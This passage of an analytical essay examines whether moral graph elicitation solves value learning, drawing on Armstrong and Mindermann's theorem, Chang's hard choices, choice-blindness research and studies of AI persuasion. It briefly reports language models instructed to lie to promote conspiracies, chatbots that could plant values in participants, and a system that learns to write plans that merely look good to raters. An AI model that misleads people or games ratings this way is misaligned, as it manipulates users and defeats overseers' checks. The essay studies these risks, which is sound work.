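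Preferences still dominate research practice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 87% used utility maximisation, at least implicitly, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and only 3% described values thickly. These figures may overstate the dominance of utility functions, because the reviewers started from four influential papers, most of them about training on human feedback, and collected later work that cited them. The reviewers agreed only 53% of the time on whether a description was thick or thin.

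### Values that people make by choosing

Ruth Chang, whose account of comprehensive values influenced the moral graph, has since proposed another reason not to look for a complete set of values. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* (Cheng) reports a talk Chang gave at Oxford in February 2025, and her draft from that April, *Aligning AI with Human Values* (Chang, 2025), develops the argument. Chang says that options like the two schools are on a par, meaning that the parent can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equal. More information may not help, because the difficulty lies in how the options relate to each other.

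Chang thinks people can respond to such hard choices by drifting or committing. Someone who drifts picks an option for a reason but does not fully stand behind it. Someone who commits stands behind the option, or some feature of it, and so gives it value it did not have before. A parent who commits to the relaxed school makes it the better choice for their family and changes what they have most reason to do later.

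Chang applies this to a hiring program that finds two candidates on a par, one more productive and the other a more creative colleague. The program should report a hard choice and leave it to the hiring committee. If the committee commits to productivity, the program gives productivity just enough extra weight to put the first candidate ahead, and uses the new weight for later applicants. Human feedback in this system updates the program as the committee's values develop, rather than correcting an estimate of values the committee already had.

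Chang adds that even a perfect prediction of the committee's commitment could not replace the commitment, because the value comes from making it. This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 theorem, in which an observer can predict everything a person would do but cannot tell which reward function is right. If Chang is correct, then in hard choices there is no right reward function yet, so there is no finished set of values to infer.

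However, a sceptic could say that commitment only changes the circumstances and doesn't create value. A family that has settled on a school, for instance, makes friends there and would lose something by leaving. The argument also covers only hard choices. Hardly anyone would say that comforting a frightened child and mocking one are on a par, so an AI could still try to learn the values that settle such cases. A supporter of ambitious value learning might even accept Chang's whole account and look for a utility function that scores futures higher when people settle hard choices themselves.

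Moral graphs fit Chang's account only in part. They can leave two values unranked, but a missing arrow might mean that the values are on a par, that participants disagreed, or that nobody compared them. PageRank still gives every card a score. In the earlier example, the weighted scores put A ahead of E even though nobody had compared them. A wisdom judgment about a stranger in a story is also not a commitment. If discipline and closeness are on a par for some family, Chang's approach would have the AI leave the choice to them, whereas a model that followed the winning card would favour one.

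Chang is leading a government-funded project, described in Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, to build AI systems that can recognise hard choices. She accepts that such systems could not fully take over hiring or sentencing, because people would still have to settle the hard cases, and that this would make the systems too slow for some uses.

### The cost of sidestepping

Moral graphs have a related limitation. Asking people whether they endorse a model's values, or whether a reply follows a card, is a useful test only where they can judge what the model is doing. Suppose an AI proposes two plans for a national school system, whose effects unfold over fifty years. Raters could check whether each plan pays attention to children's curiosity, but might not know which would leave children more curious. A system that maximised their ratings would learn to write plans that look good to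 them.

Ambitious value learning was meant for cases where no human can tell which plan is better, since an AI with the right utility function could still choose the better one. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that people could check values an AI adds to the graph, but approving a value is easier than judging whether a fifty-year plan serves it. If a moral graph is safe only because a language model pursues its values mildly, that safety may disappear once a much more capable system optimises hard for the ratings. So someone who defends the method by saying it was never meant to provide a utility function that is safe to maximise cannot also rely on it to make such a system safe.

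## The case that moral graphs only move the problem

If people cannot check what a capable AI does with a moral graph, the AI's developers have to rely on the wisdom judgments used to build the graph. A sceptic can object that these judgments need interpreting just as much as actions do. Nobody seems to have made this objection to moral graphs in print, but it combines points that Armstrong, Mindermann and Shah made before the method existed.

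### An answer is one more action

In the 2018 model, a policy covers every situation a person could face, including being asked a question. Adding one situation to the nagging parent example is therefore enough to include a wisdom judgment. At homework time, the parent can still nag or encourage. In the new situation, a researcher asks whether someone who moved from discipline to closeness became wiser, and the parent can say yes or no. Reward function D (discipline) also gives "no" a score of 1 and "yes" a score of −1, because a parent who wants discipline and answers accordingly would say no. Reward function C (closeness) reverses all four scores.

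Suppose the parent nags and then says yes. The natural explanation combines C with a planner under which the parent fails to act on C at homework time but answers sincerely. Armstrong and Mindermann's method of negating both parts produces a rival explanation. It combines D, the reverse of C, with a planner under which the parent acts on their values at homework time but answers against them. In this explanation, the parent wants discipline, enforces it, and tells the researcher what good parents are supposed to say. A third explanation requires no irrationality, because the parent may want both an obedient child and the researcher's approval.

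| What the parent wants | Planner | Behaviour | What an AI serving the parent would do at homework time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness (C) | Lapses at homework time, answers sincerely | Nags, says yes | Encourage |
| Discipline (D) | Acts on D at homework time, answers against it | Nags, says yes | Nag |
| Discipline at home and approval from the researcher | Rational in both situations | Nags, says yes | Nag |

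If an AI takes over the evening routine, flipping a coin still gives the lowest regret it can guarantee. Asking more questions does not help alone, because the AI also doesn't know whether the parent answered each one sincerely and with a clear head. Any reward function that scores "yes" and "no" differently fits everything the parent said under some assumption about which answers were sound.

Answers can still be useful to an observer who assumes how they relate to what people want. In the favourable reading, the observer set r, the probability that a parent's answer matches what the parent wants, at 0.95, which made closeness more likely than discipline after a "yes". An observer with the same starting odds who set r at 0.1 would conclude from the same "yes" that discipline was 81 times as likely as closeness, so the sceptic asks where the value of r comes from.

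### Asking people which answers to trust

In a 2017 post, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considered an obvious remedy, which is to train an AI on a database of labelled lies and half-truths so that it discounts unreliable answers. But people would have to supply the labels, which Armstrong described as "just asking humans again, at a meta level". Someone who is unreliable when they say "I am not racist" may be just as unreliable when they add that they were telling the truth. If other people do the labelling, the AI uses one group's biases to assess another's.

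A follow-up question to the parent shows how little this may achieve. With r at 0.9, closeness and discipline are equally likely after the first "yes". Suppose the researcher then asks whether the parent meant it, and that 99% of sincere parents and 90% of insincere ones say they did. If this parent says so too, closeness becomes only 1.1 times as likely as discipline. These percentages are also assumptions, and checking them would take another question.

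The moral graph trial relied on participants to say whether a merged card represented them and whether their value had ended up in a fair position. Their high approval is good evidence for the graph only if people can tell when a card has captured what they care about.

Armstrong thought a system trained on many statements about values, and on statements about those statements, might work reasonably well in ordinary cases. But he expected it to have "some hideous edge case failures" if developers treated its output as the definition of human values.

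### Choosing the categories first

Armstrong then asked how people can tell biases from values. In the anchoring experiment, irrelevant digits changed what people would pay. Armstrong imagined a second version, in which the seller compliments some buyers and insults others, and a third, in which the buyers also know that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. The effect on the price might be the same in all three, yet Armstrong would call the first a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second something in between. We make this distinction because we think people care about pride and reputation but not about random numbers.

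One reader commented that someone who greatly enjoyed anchoring on numbers might sensibly pay for the experience, as people pay for other pleasures. To call anchoring a bias, we need an account of "the sort of things we care about", and we cannot infer that from behaviour alone.

Armstrong proposed providing part of that account in advance. Developers would first choose the emotions and narratives (stories people tell about themselves and others) that they considered important. They would train an AI to recognise these in people, imperfectly but better than chance. The AI would then study people's answers, using the categories to interpret them and to ask its own questions. It would judge for itself how reliable the answers were, without anyone labelling them true or false. Armstrong thought this would be more stable than letting an AI invent its own categories, and hoped it could find subconscious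 preferences that people would endorse if they knew about them.

Moral graph elicitation follows the same order. Klingefjord and colleagues first decided that values are constitutive attentional policies and that a wiser value clarifies or balances an earlier one. GPT-4 then used these categories to question participants and interpret their answers. Their definition of a value is one attempt at the account that Armstrong's reader asked for.

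But Armstrong's categories include emotions, which an AI might detect without relying on what people say they value. If a parent insists that discipline matters most but looks ashamed after every evening of nagging, the AI could weigh the shame against the statement. The moral graph procedure has no such second source of evidence, because it takes participants' wisdom judgments as given and goes with the majority. Participants can check this process more easily than an AI's reading of their emotions, but it gives developers no way to catch a judgment that most people get wrong.

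Armstrong's approach also needs assumptions. The ashamed parent, for example, may regret nagging, or may only worry that the neighbours heard. Armstrong conceded that people's narratives are as inconsistent and incomplete as their values, and that people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies in very different ways.

### A person has more than one answer

Armstrong and Mindermann gave several reasons why an AI could not simply adopt people's assessments of their own rationality. People are partly blind to their own biases, and researchers identified many common biases only recently, which suggests that people cannot reliably spot them by intuition. Judgments of other people's behaviour also vary. In 1984, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An account of someone's values and errors therefore also reflects the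 culture, personality and history of whoever gives it.

This matters even when people give accounts of themselves. The policy in the 2018 model specifies what the parent would say after every possible history. The parent might say yes after a story that favours closeness, no after one that favours discipline, and something else after a terrible week. Someone has to decide which answer counts, and the moral graph procedure uses the one that people give after reading a story written by GPT-4.

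A defender could say that the story helps people see more clearly, so their answer after reading it is better. An appendix to the 2018 paper shows why this is hard to establish. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an AI that can either leave a person alone or override their behaviour, for example through propaganda or drugs. Two accounts of the overridden person predict the same behaviour. In one, the person is still rational and wants different things in the new condition. In the other, they want what they always wanted and the AI has made them act against it.

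Armstrong and Mindermann define an override as an action that puts someone in a situation where their behaviour serves their reward function badly. By that test, a story that turns the parent's "no" into a "yes" is harmless if the parent wanted closeness all along, but an override if the parent wanted discipline. Applying the test requires knowing what the parent wants, which the wisdom judgment was supposed to reveal.

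### When speech and action disagree

In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah suggested assuming that inferences from speech and action should mostly agree, with rules for cases where they do not. Moral graph elicitation does not check speech against action. The chatbot asks participants about their past choices, but nobody observes those choices.

The assumption that people mostly speak and act in line with their values can't decide between C and D for a parent who nags once and says yes once, because each leaves one piece of behaviour unexplained. With more evidence it can help. Suppose the parent encourages on 17 evenings out of 20, nags on the other three, and says yes. If the parent wants closeness, only the three evenings of nagging are lapses. If the parent wants discipline, the 17 evenings of encouragement and the yes are all lapses. An observer who makes the assumption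 will therefore choose closeness. Without the assumption, agreement between the parent's words and actions would not be enough, because a parent who wanted discipline could go against it in both.

Moral graphs depend on a rule for cases where what people say conflicts with what they do, and that rule is harder to choose. A parent who has just realised that closeness is wiser than nagging will probably keep nagging for a while out of habit. If the rule discounted statements that conflict with behaviour, it would discard judgments about recent moral growth, which a moral graph needs most. But if it always favoured statements, it would accept those of parents who only say what good parents are supposed to say.

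Shah also mentioned the assumption that lying about values is similar to lying about facts. An AI could use this to estimate r by checking whether the child had finished his homework when the parent said so, measuring how often the parent told the truth, and applying the result to the parent's wisdom judgments. This would limit the regress, because some of the evidence would come from outside the parent's answers about values. But it works better for lies than for self-deception, because a parent can report accurately on homework and still be wrong about why it matters to them.

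### Whose assumptions enter

If wisdom judgments need assumptions, it matters who makes those assumptions. Klingefjord and colleagues present the moral graph as built by participants, who did write the first messages, approve the cards and vote. But the researchers chose what "wiser" means, and GPT-4 chose which pairs of values to compare. A comparison that GPT-4 never proposed could not become an arrow, however many people would have agreed with it.

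The card format also contains a mistake model. In its August 2023 design, the Meaning Alignment Institute said that "white supremacy" and "making the suckers pay" do not count as values under its definition. When a participant offers something like this, the chatbot looks for a relatable motive behind it, such as protecting a community, until the participant agrees that this was the underlying value. In a footnote to its October report, the institute concedes that a rule does not always have a value beneath it. In that case, the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person.

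The model may often be right. Some people who repeat a hateful slogan probably do care most about protecting their community, and a chatbot should not adopt the slogan either way. But the interview is not designed to identify participants who value dominating others, so a successful interview is little evidence that nobody does. The institute also said that a language model words the cards in a way that makes them easier for people of different ideologies to embrace, so some of the agreement between Republicans and Democrats in the trial may come from the wording.

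The 2023 design makes a similar assumption about cycles in people's judgments. The institute expected cycles to appear when groups voted for their own interests instead of what was wise, and suggested removing the arrows and erasing the related votes. Two groups could also produce a cycle by sincerely disagreeing about what is wise, and erasing their votes would then treat a moral disagreement as misuse of the system.

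Participants bring their own assumptions when they judge strangers in stories. A commenter on Shah's post suggested that people infer one another's goals by using their similar brains to simulate each other, and that they have more trouble with people whose brains work unusually. If so, a majority vote may work well only for characters who resemble most participants.

The institute warned of some of these dangers before the trial. It said the chatbot could "lead the witness" by suggesting cards that did not reflect a participant's position, or even by planting values that served whoever ran the system.

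### What "Religious Adherence" leaves out

The published interview with the Christian participant shows how such a card can come about. The participant described learning to think about other people's feelings, consider the full outcome of an action, and look to the Bible for guidance. The "Religious Adherence" card lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that align with the user's religious beliefs, the consequences of not adhering to them, and situations where those beliefs guide the user's decisions. The participant never mentioned loyalty or blessing. The card may have been someone else's, matched to this participant by the merging software, but the paper does not report whether it was.

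Before accepting the card "only with fellow Christians", the participant had answered "No", saying that they could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion because that would be a lie. The chatbot then got a yes by asking more narrowly whether the card reflected what ChatGPT should consider when talking to this participant.

At least two accounts of the participant's values fit this conversation. In one, the participant values living by one's faith, and the claim that other religions are false is a doctrine they have attached to that value. In the other, the truth of Christianity is what matters, and faithfulness to a false religion has no value. The card reflects the first account, although the participant's objections favour the second. The ambiguity is the same as with the nagging parent, except that here all the evidence is speech.

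Klingefjord and colleagues present the case as a success because the card is less ideological than the participant's first message. But if the user is Muslim, either this card or the winning value, "Faith-anchored personal growth", could lead ChatGPT to give the encouragement the participant objected to.

An appendix to the paper reports that 89% of people whose value others had judged less wise endorsed the winning value over their own. But the main text describes the question as being about whether the values were placed fairly, and someone can accept their value's position as fair without preferring the value above it. The paper does not report how the Christian participant answered.

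Developers may have good reason to stop a chatbot that serves people of every religion from telling Muslims that their faith is false. But that reason concerns fairness between users, not what this participant values. If developers leave out the participant's condition for that reason, they should record it as a value they declined to follow.

### Explicit assumptions and hidden ones

Defenders of moral graphs can reply that every method has to assume something, and that Armstrong and Mindermann themselves wanted minimal normative assumptions rather than none. Armstrong anticipated a similar complaint in 2017. He admitted that training an AI to recognise emotions also depends on people's labels, because everything we train an AI on is essentially human answers of some sort. But he thought some ways of using those answers were better than others.

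On this view, the assumptions behind a moral graph should be few and open to inspection, and Klingefjord and colleagues did a good deal to meet that standard. They published their definitions, code and prompts, and the institute released the trial data and a tool for exploring the graph. Anyone can trace a winning value back to what participants said. The faults in the "Religious Adherence" card support this reply, because outsiders can find them only because the researchers published the transcript. When an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality misreads someone, the mistake may be hidden in a reward function that nobody can read.

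Openness also makes some errors fairly easy to fix. An auditor does not need a theory of what a participant really values to see that the participant said "only with fellow Christians" and that this condition is missing from the card. Developers could then add the condition and stop the chatbot from misdescribing how they will use the card.

But some of the assumptions remain hidden. GPT-4's output determined which changes of values counted as plausible and what each story emphasised, and its prompts do not show why it produced that output. A reader commenting on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, the forum post that announced the paper, asked whether the researchers had measured how sensible variations in the process changed their results. The published trial used one language model and one definition of wisdom. The researchers could, for instance, repeat it with another model,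 or with a definition from a religious tradition, and see which arrows remained.

An audit also cannot establish that a wisdom judgment is sound. An auditor can confirm that ten people said yes to a story about discipline and closeness, but not whether they were right to, which the theorem leaves open. This part of the objection still holds, because moral graphs replace the question of when people's actions reflect their values with the question of when their wisdom judgments do.

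The new question may still be easier, because researchers can test some answers for consistency, for example by telling a story in both directions. But even for this test, they must judge whether the two stories are alike in everything that matters, and as Armstrong pointed out, much of what we call rationality is a theory about which differences should not matter. Consistent answers can also be unsound, since the parent who wants discipline but always answers against it would pass every such test.

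## How far people's wisdom judgments can be trusted

A parent who always answers against their own values would pass any test of consistency, but such parents are probably rare. People are much more likely to answer hastily, go along with a well-told story, or give a different answer next month. Researchers can test for these errors, and the results matter to all three views of moral graphs. If wisdom judgments supply the assumptions that ambitious value learning lacked, they have to be right more often than not. If moral graphs sidestep the problem, the endorsement that makes them legitimate has to be participants' own. If moral graphs only move the problem, the damage depends on how often the judgments are wrong.

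### How many people stand behind an arrow

Because each participant judged only three stories, the trial's arrows are based on an average of at most 15 judgments each. The true average is probably lower, because some judgments concerned pairs of values that never became arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report how many people voted on each arrow, but the numbers were probably uneven, since GPT-4 kept writing new stories during the trial and the earlier ones had longer to collect votes.

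Suppose 12 out of 15 readers say that the person in a story became wiser. If those readers were a random sample of Americans, the share of all Americans who would agree could plausibly be from 55% to 93%. With a bare majority of 8 out of 15, the range would be 30% to 75%, so the arrow might not have majority support.

The software gave people stories about values similar to their own, so the readers of a given story were not a random sample. An arrow between two religious values, for example, probably comes mostly from the votes of religious participants. They may know more about the subject than other people, but the 15 or so people who voted on an arrow may not represent the country, even though the full sample did.

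Even so, participants agreed more than they would have by chance. Disagreement about direction led the Meaning Alignment Institute to drop only two possible arrows. If people had chosen at random between "wiser" and "less wise", a large minority would have opposed almost every arrow. Participants may have agreed because they recognised the same improvement, or because they had all read the same persuasive story.

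### What 89% of participants agreed to

Klingefjord and colleagues describe their 89% figure in the main text as the share of participants who thought their value had a fair position in the graph, but in an appendix as the share who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The appendix cites the main text for the figure, so both passages probably describe the same question.

Endorsement is a stronger claim than acceptance, since a losing candidate can accept the count and still vote for themselves in the next election. The main text also covers participants in general, while the appendix covers only those whose value lost. The value one step up the graph is not necessarily the one that won.

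The difference matters because the paper relies on the stronger version elsewhere. In their discussion of superintelligence, Klingefjord and colleagues say that participants "retroactively endorsed" values that others had considered wiser. They infer that people could evaluate moral reasoning by a system more capable than themselves. That inference holds only if participants followed the reasoning and changed their minds. A participant could instead have called the placement fair because the procedure had counted everybody's votes. To distinguish the two, the researchers could have asked participants which of the two values they now wanted ChatGPT to use.

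The finding that 89.1% felt well represented concerns only how well the cards matched people, and a card can match someone perfectly even if the value on it is mistaken. For example, a husband in 1850 might have felt very well represented by a card about a wife's obedience.

People can also be pleased with a conversation that has misled them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than those who heard the case against it, and their trust in AI increased more. The high satisfaction in the moral graph trial therefore does not rule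 out that the chatbot misled participants, though neither result shows that it did.

### Stories that run in one direction

Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write stories that present each change of values as a gain. They list model bias among the method's limitations and say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway participants. They hope to replace the generated stories with real ones from participants' interviews. That would remove GPT-4's inventions, but real stories are also one-sided, because people usually describe a change of values from the standpoint of the value they now hold.

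The paper reports no reversed stories, although they would be easy to write. In the published example, the narrator gives up discipline for curiosity after a chat about astronomy. In a reversed version, the narrator might start out believing that curiosity is all a child needs. Her son takes up chess, then the guitar, then astronomy, and drops each one as soon as it becomes difficult. Eventually they agree on half an hour of practice a day, and in the spring he plays a whole piece for his grandmother. The narrator realises that discipline gave his curiosity time to develop.

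Many people who accepted the first story might accept this one too. A simple model shows what their answers would mean. Suppose a share s of readers say "yes" to any well-told story, and the rest answer from a settled view. Among the rest, a share q think curiosity is wiser than discipline, and the others think the opposite. Then

yes to the original story = s + (1 − s) × q

yes to the reversed story = s + (1 − s) × (1 − q)

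The two results add up to 1 + s, so researchers who had both could work out s and then q. With only the original story, they cannot separate the two. Here are four ways in which 80% of readers could say yes to the original:

| Yes to the original story | Yes to the reversed story | Readers swayed by any story (s) | Share of the rest who think curiosity wiser (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
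| 80% | 50% | 30% | 71% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 70% | 33% |

In the last row, most readers with a settled view think discipline is wiser, yet the trial's procedure would draw an arrow towards curiosity. Real readers would not divide this neatly, since some would be unsure and some would accept both stories because each value suits a different child. But the published results are consistent with every row.

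Reversed stories would also test a condition that the Meaning Alignment Institute set for itself. In its October 2023 report, the Institute says that a superintelligent AI could extend the graph only if the moral reasoning is "hard to counterfeit", meaning that the AI can't write good-sounding reasoning for whatever change it chooses. If participants accepted stories in both directions, GPT-4 could already counterfeit moral reasoning in 2023.

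### What people can report about themselves

The moral graph interview depends on people's reports of what they attend to when they choose, but psychologists have long doubted that people know why they choose as they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when asked. The interview covers choices that matter to people, which they may remember and understand better than a choice of stockings, but the experiment shows that a sincere and sensible-sounding answer can still be wrong.

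Moral opinions are open to a similar error. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, surveyed 160 people's moral opinions on a form that secretly reversed two of the statements. When participants went back over their answers, 69% failed to notice at least one of the changes, a failure researchers call choice blindness, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

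Strandberg and colleagues followed it up in *False beliefs and confabulation can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes* (2018). Their 140 participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When participants rated the same issues again a week later, their opinions had moved towards the altered answers, and had moved further if the researchers had asked them to give reasons. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results.

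Nearly all participants approved the card they had after merging, even though someone else had written some of those cards. This may be because the merging worked well, but the choice blindness experiments suggest that some people would also approve a card that did not fit them. The 2018 result is especially worrying for an interview that keeps asking for reasons, because a participant who accepts the chatbot's mistaken summary and then gives reasons for it may come to believe it.

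The order of questions can also change moral judgments. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave professional philosophers and other academics versions of the trolley problem, a set of cases about sacrificing one person to save several. The order of the cases affected people's answers, and philosophers were no less susceptible than the others. In Klingefjord and colleagues' trial, participants judged three stories in a row, right after a long conversation about one of their own values. The researchers do not report whether the order made a difference.

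### How far language models move opinions

Since the 2023 trial, researchers have measured how much language models can change people's views, mostly on politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, about as long as the whole moral graph procedure.

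Ordinary people recruited as persuaders moved opinions 4.7 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. On the same measure, elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions by only 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and prepared for them. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

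The AI's advantage came from the amount of information it could produce. It wrote 294 words per reply on average and answered almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

A transition story is much shorter than these conversations, but short texts can also persuade. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) compared a single generic message with messages tailored to the reader and interactive conversations. All of them changed attitudes, and the more elaborate versions did little better than the generic message. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which written messages shifted the policy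 views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 points. Telling readers that an AI or a human expert had written the message made no difference.

The effect can almost disappear under more natural conditions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot. One version covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, it had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

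Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds no evidence that the large effects in studies carry over to the real world. But this offers little reassurance about moral graphs, because elicitation is itself a kind of survey. It pays people to read a story about a particular change of values and asks for their verdict immediately. In that respect it is much more like the single conversation that moved attitudes by 21 points than the eight weeks that moved them by one point.

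### From political opinions to wisdom judgments

If stories influence wisdom judgments as strongly as the open conversation influenced views on economic policy, an arrow that 70% of readers endorsed would have had only 49% support without the story, but one with 90% support would still have had a comfortable majority. The trial's rules discarded arrows when answers varied too much, so those that remained may mostly have had large majorities, but the published reports do not give the percentages.

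There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect. First, the political experiments told the model to change people's minds, whereas GPT-4 was asked to make a change of values plausible. Second, much of the persuasive effect seems to come from facts. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers removed one ingredient at a time from AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories. A model that gave relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade still lowered belief by 11.6 points. A model told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument did much worse. The story about astronomy contains no evidence about how children learn, so it lacks what made those conversations effective.

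However, a reader who has no facts to check may also find less to object to. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in persuading a machine. Someone reading a transition story cannot argue back at all and can only answer "yes", "no" or "not sure".

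Stories about outgrowing a value may have a further advantage. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes experiments in which a model tried to strengthen or weaken people's existing views on issues such as housing and immigration. The model reduced people's confidence in their views, with effects lasting up to 21 days, but could not increase it. Every transition story describes someone losing confidence in an old value. A participant who had interviewed about discipline might therefore read the story, come to doubt discipline without becoming any surer about curiosity, and still say that the narrator became wiser.

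It is unclear whether a warning would help. In two studies with 3,208 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that people were harder to persuade after reading that developers can prompt a chatbot to persuade and to present information selectively. But *Just the Facts* found no detectable weakening of the AI's persuasive effect when some participants were told that it would try to persuade them. The moral graph software could easily show participants a warning that a model wrote the story to make the change look good, and that another model could have written the reverse.

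Accuracy is harder to enforce. Costello and colleagues found that models could both raise and lower belief in conspiracies, and were not consistently better at lowering it. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less able to mislead people. But a story about an invented person's growth makes hardly any factual claims, so the same instruction would barely change either the original or the reversed version.

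### Whether reflection makes judgments steadier

Klingefjord and colleagues say that their stories borrow from deliberative democracy, in which people learn from one another before they decide. Some evidence suggests that deliberation makes a group's judgments more coherent. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues analysed deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, talks in small groups and questions experts. Afterwards, people's rankings of the options were more likely to fit a single line, such as from less to more public spending, with each person preferring options closer to their favourite. When everyone's rankings fit such a line, majority votes cannot produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

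This is encouraging for moral graphs, which assume that wisdom judgments are transitive. The improvement was larger on issues that people had thought about less beforehand and among people who seemed to have deliberated better, and it did not depend on people agreeing more. But participants in a deliberative poll hear from several sides, whereas in the moral graph trial participants did not talk to each other and each story gave the case for one direction.

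Thinking harder alone may not make people's judgments more reliable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case, but the order of the cases affected them as much as it affected the other participants. Hearing the other side seems to help more, since after Costello and colleagues used models to increase people's belief in conspiracies, they could reverse the effect by having a model correct it. An improved procedure might therefore show each participant the best story for moving from one value to the other, and the best story for the reverse, before asking which change, if either, was a gain in wisdom.

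### Tests that would tell the difference

To find out how much the stories influence people's judgments, researchers could first randomly assign participants to read the original story, the reversed story, or only the two values cards. With 100 readers in each group, the margin of error would be at most 10 percentage points. Testing ten arrows this way would take 3,000 judgments, or three from each of 1,000 participants. If people who saw only the cards agreed with those who read the original story, and most readers of the reversed story rejected it, the worry about leading stories would largely disappear for those arrows.

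A retest would show whether the judgments last. Since the weakening effect on political attitudes persisted for up to 21 days, researchers would need to wait several months, then ask about the same values without repeating the story. Some people will have changed their minds for good reasons, and a moral graph is supposed to record that kind of development. A comparison group who had never read the story would help to separate those changes from the story's fading influence. If the original participants drifted back towards that group's answers, the story had probably produced part of their first judgment.

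Changing the model would show how much the results depend on the interviewer. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Moral graphs might also vary with the model. Researchers should change the interviewer, which shapes the cards, separately from the storyteller, which shapes the arrows. They would also need to interview some people twice with the same model, because a person's cards could differ from one day to another even when the model stays the same.

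According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech*, the chatbot double-checks that it is not "incepting values in people's minds". But a person it had influenced might also confirm their values card, so confirmation is weak evidence that it had no influence. A better check would borrow from the choice blindness experiments and show some participants, in place of their own card, one from a stranger who discussed the same scenario. If 95% accepted their own card and only 10% accepted the stranger's, acceptance would be strong evidence that a card was really the participant's own. If 60% accepted the stranger's, acceptance would multiply the odds that it was by only about 1.6.

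The hardest test would compare judgments with what people later do. A parent who calls curiosity wiser but goes on enforcing homework may have failed to live up to the judgment or may never have believed it, so one parent's behaviour is weak evidence. But Klingefjord and colleagues' definition of wisdom implies a prediction about groups. If curiosity is wiser than discipline when motivation is an issue, parents who have learned to choose by curiosity should no longer need discipline in that situation. Researchers could follow parents who have made that change, and others who have moved from curiosity to discipline, and record how many go back within a year or two. If few of the first group went back and many of the second did, the arrow from discipline to curiosity would have support that didn't depend on anyone's reaction to a story.

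The same study could test Klingefjord and colleagues' claim, on which the whole procedure relies, that participants can evaluate moral reasoning "without having lived through it themselves". Parents who had lived through the change and people who had not could both judge the original story. If the two groups disagreed, a majority vote among people who lacked the experience would be a poor substitute for it.

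## What moral graphs share with extrapolated volition

If people who have never lived by a value judge it poorly, one remedy is to work out what they would think with the knowledge and experience they lack. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed an AI that would do this for all of humanity and act on the result. Klingefjord and colleagues call coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) perhaps the most popular account of what an AI should optimise, and offer the moral graph as a more transparent alternative. (They date the essay to 2001, but its text is marked as current in May 2004.) The two proposals have more in common than this contrast suggests.

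### What CEV asks an AI to work out

Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Fred has decided to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and this is what Yudkowsky means by Fred's volition. An AI would extrapolate this volition by using information about Fred's mind and the world to calculate what he would choose if he were better informed.

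The definition of CEV has eight clauses, most of which have a rough counterpart in moral graph elicitation:

| Clause | What it means | Closest feature of a moral graph |
|---|---|---|
| If we knew more | Fred asks for box B once he knows where the diamond is | A story gives readers a reason to reconsider a value, though few facts |
| Thought faster | After another week's thought, someone finds a simpler way to get a banana | The interview and stories prompt a few minutes of reflection |
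| Were more the people we wished we were | Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but wishes he were free of hatred, so the decision does not count | A card lists only what someone regards as part of living well |
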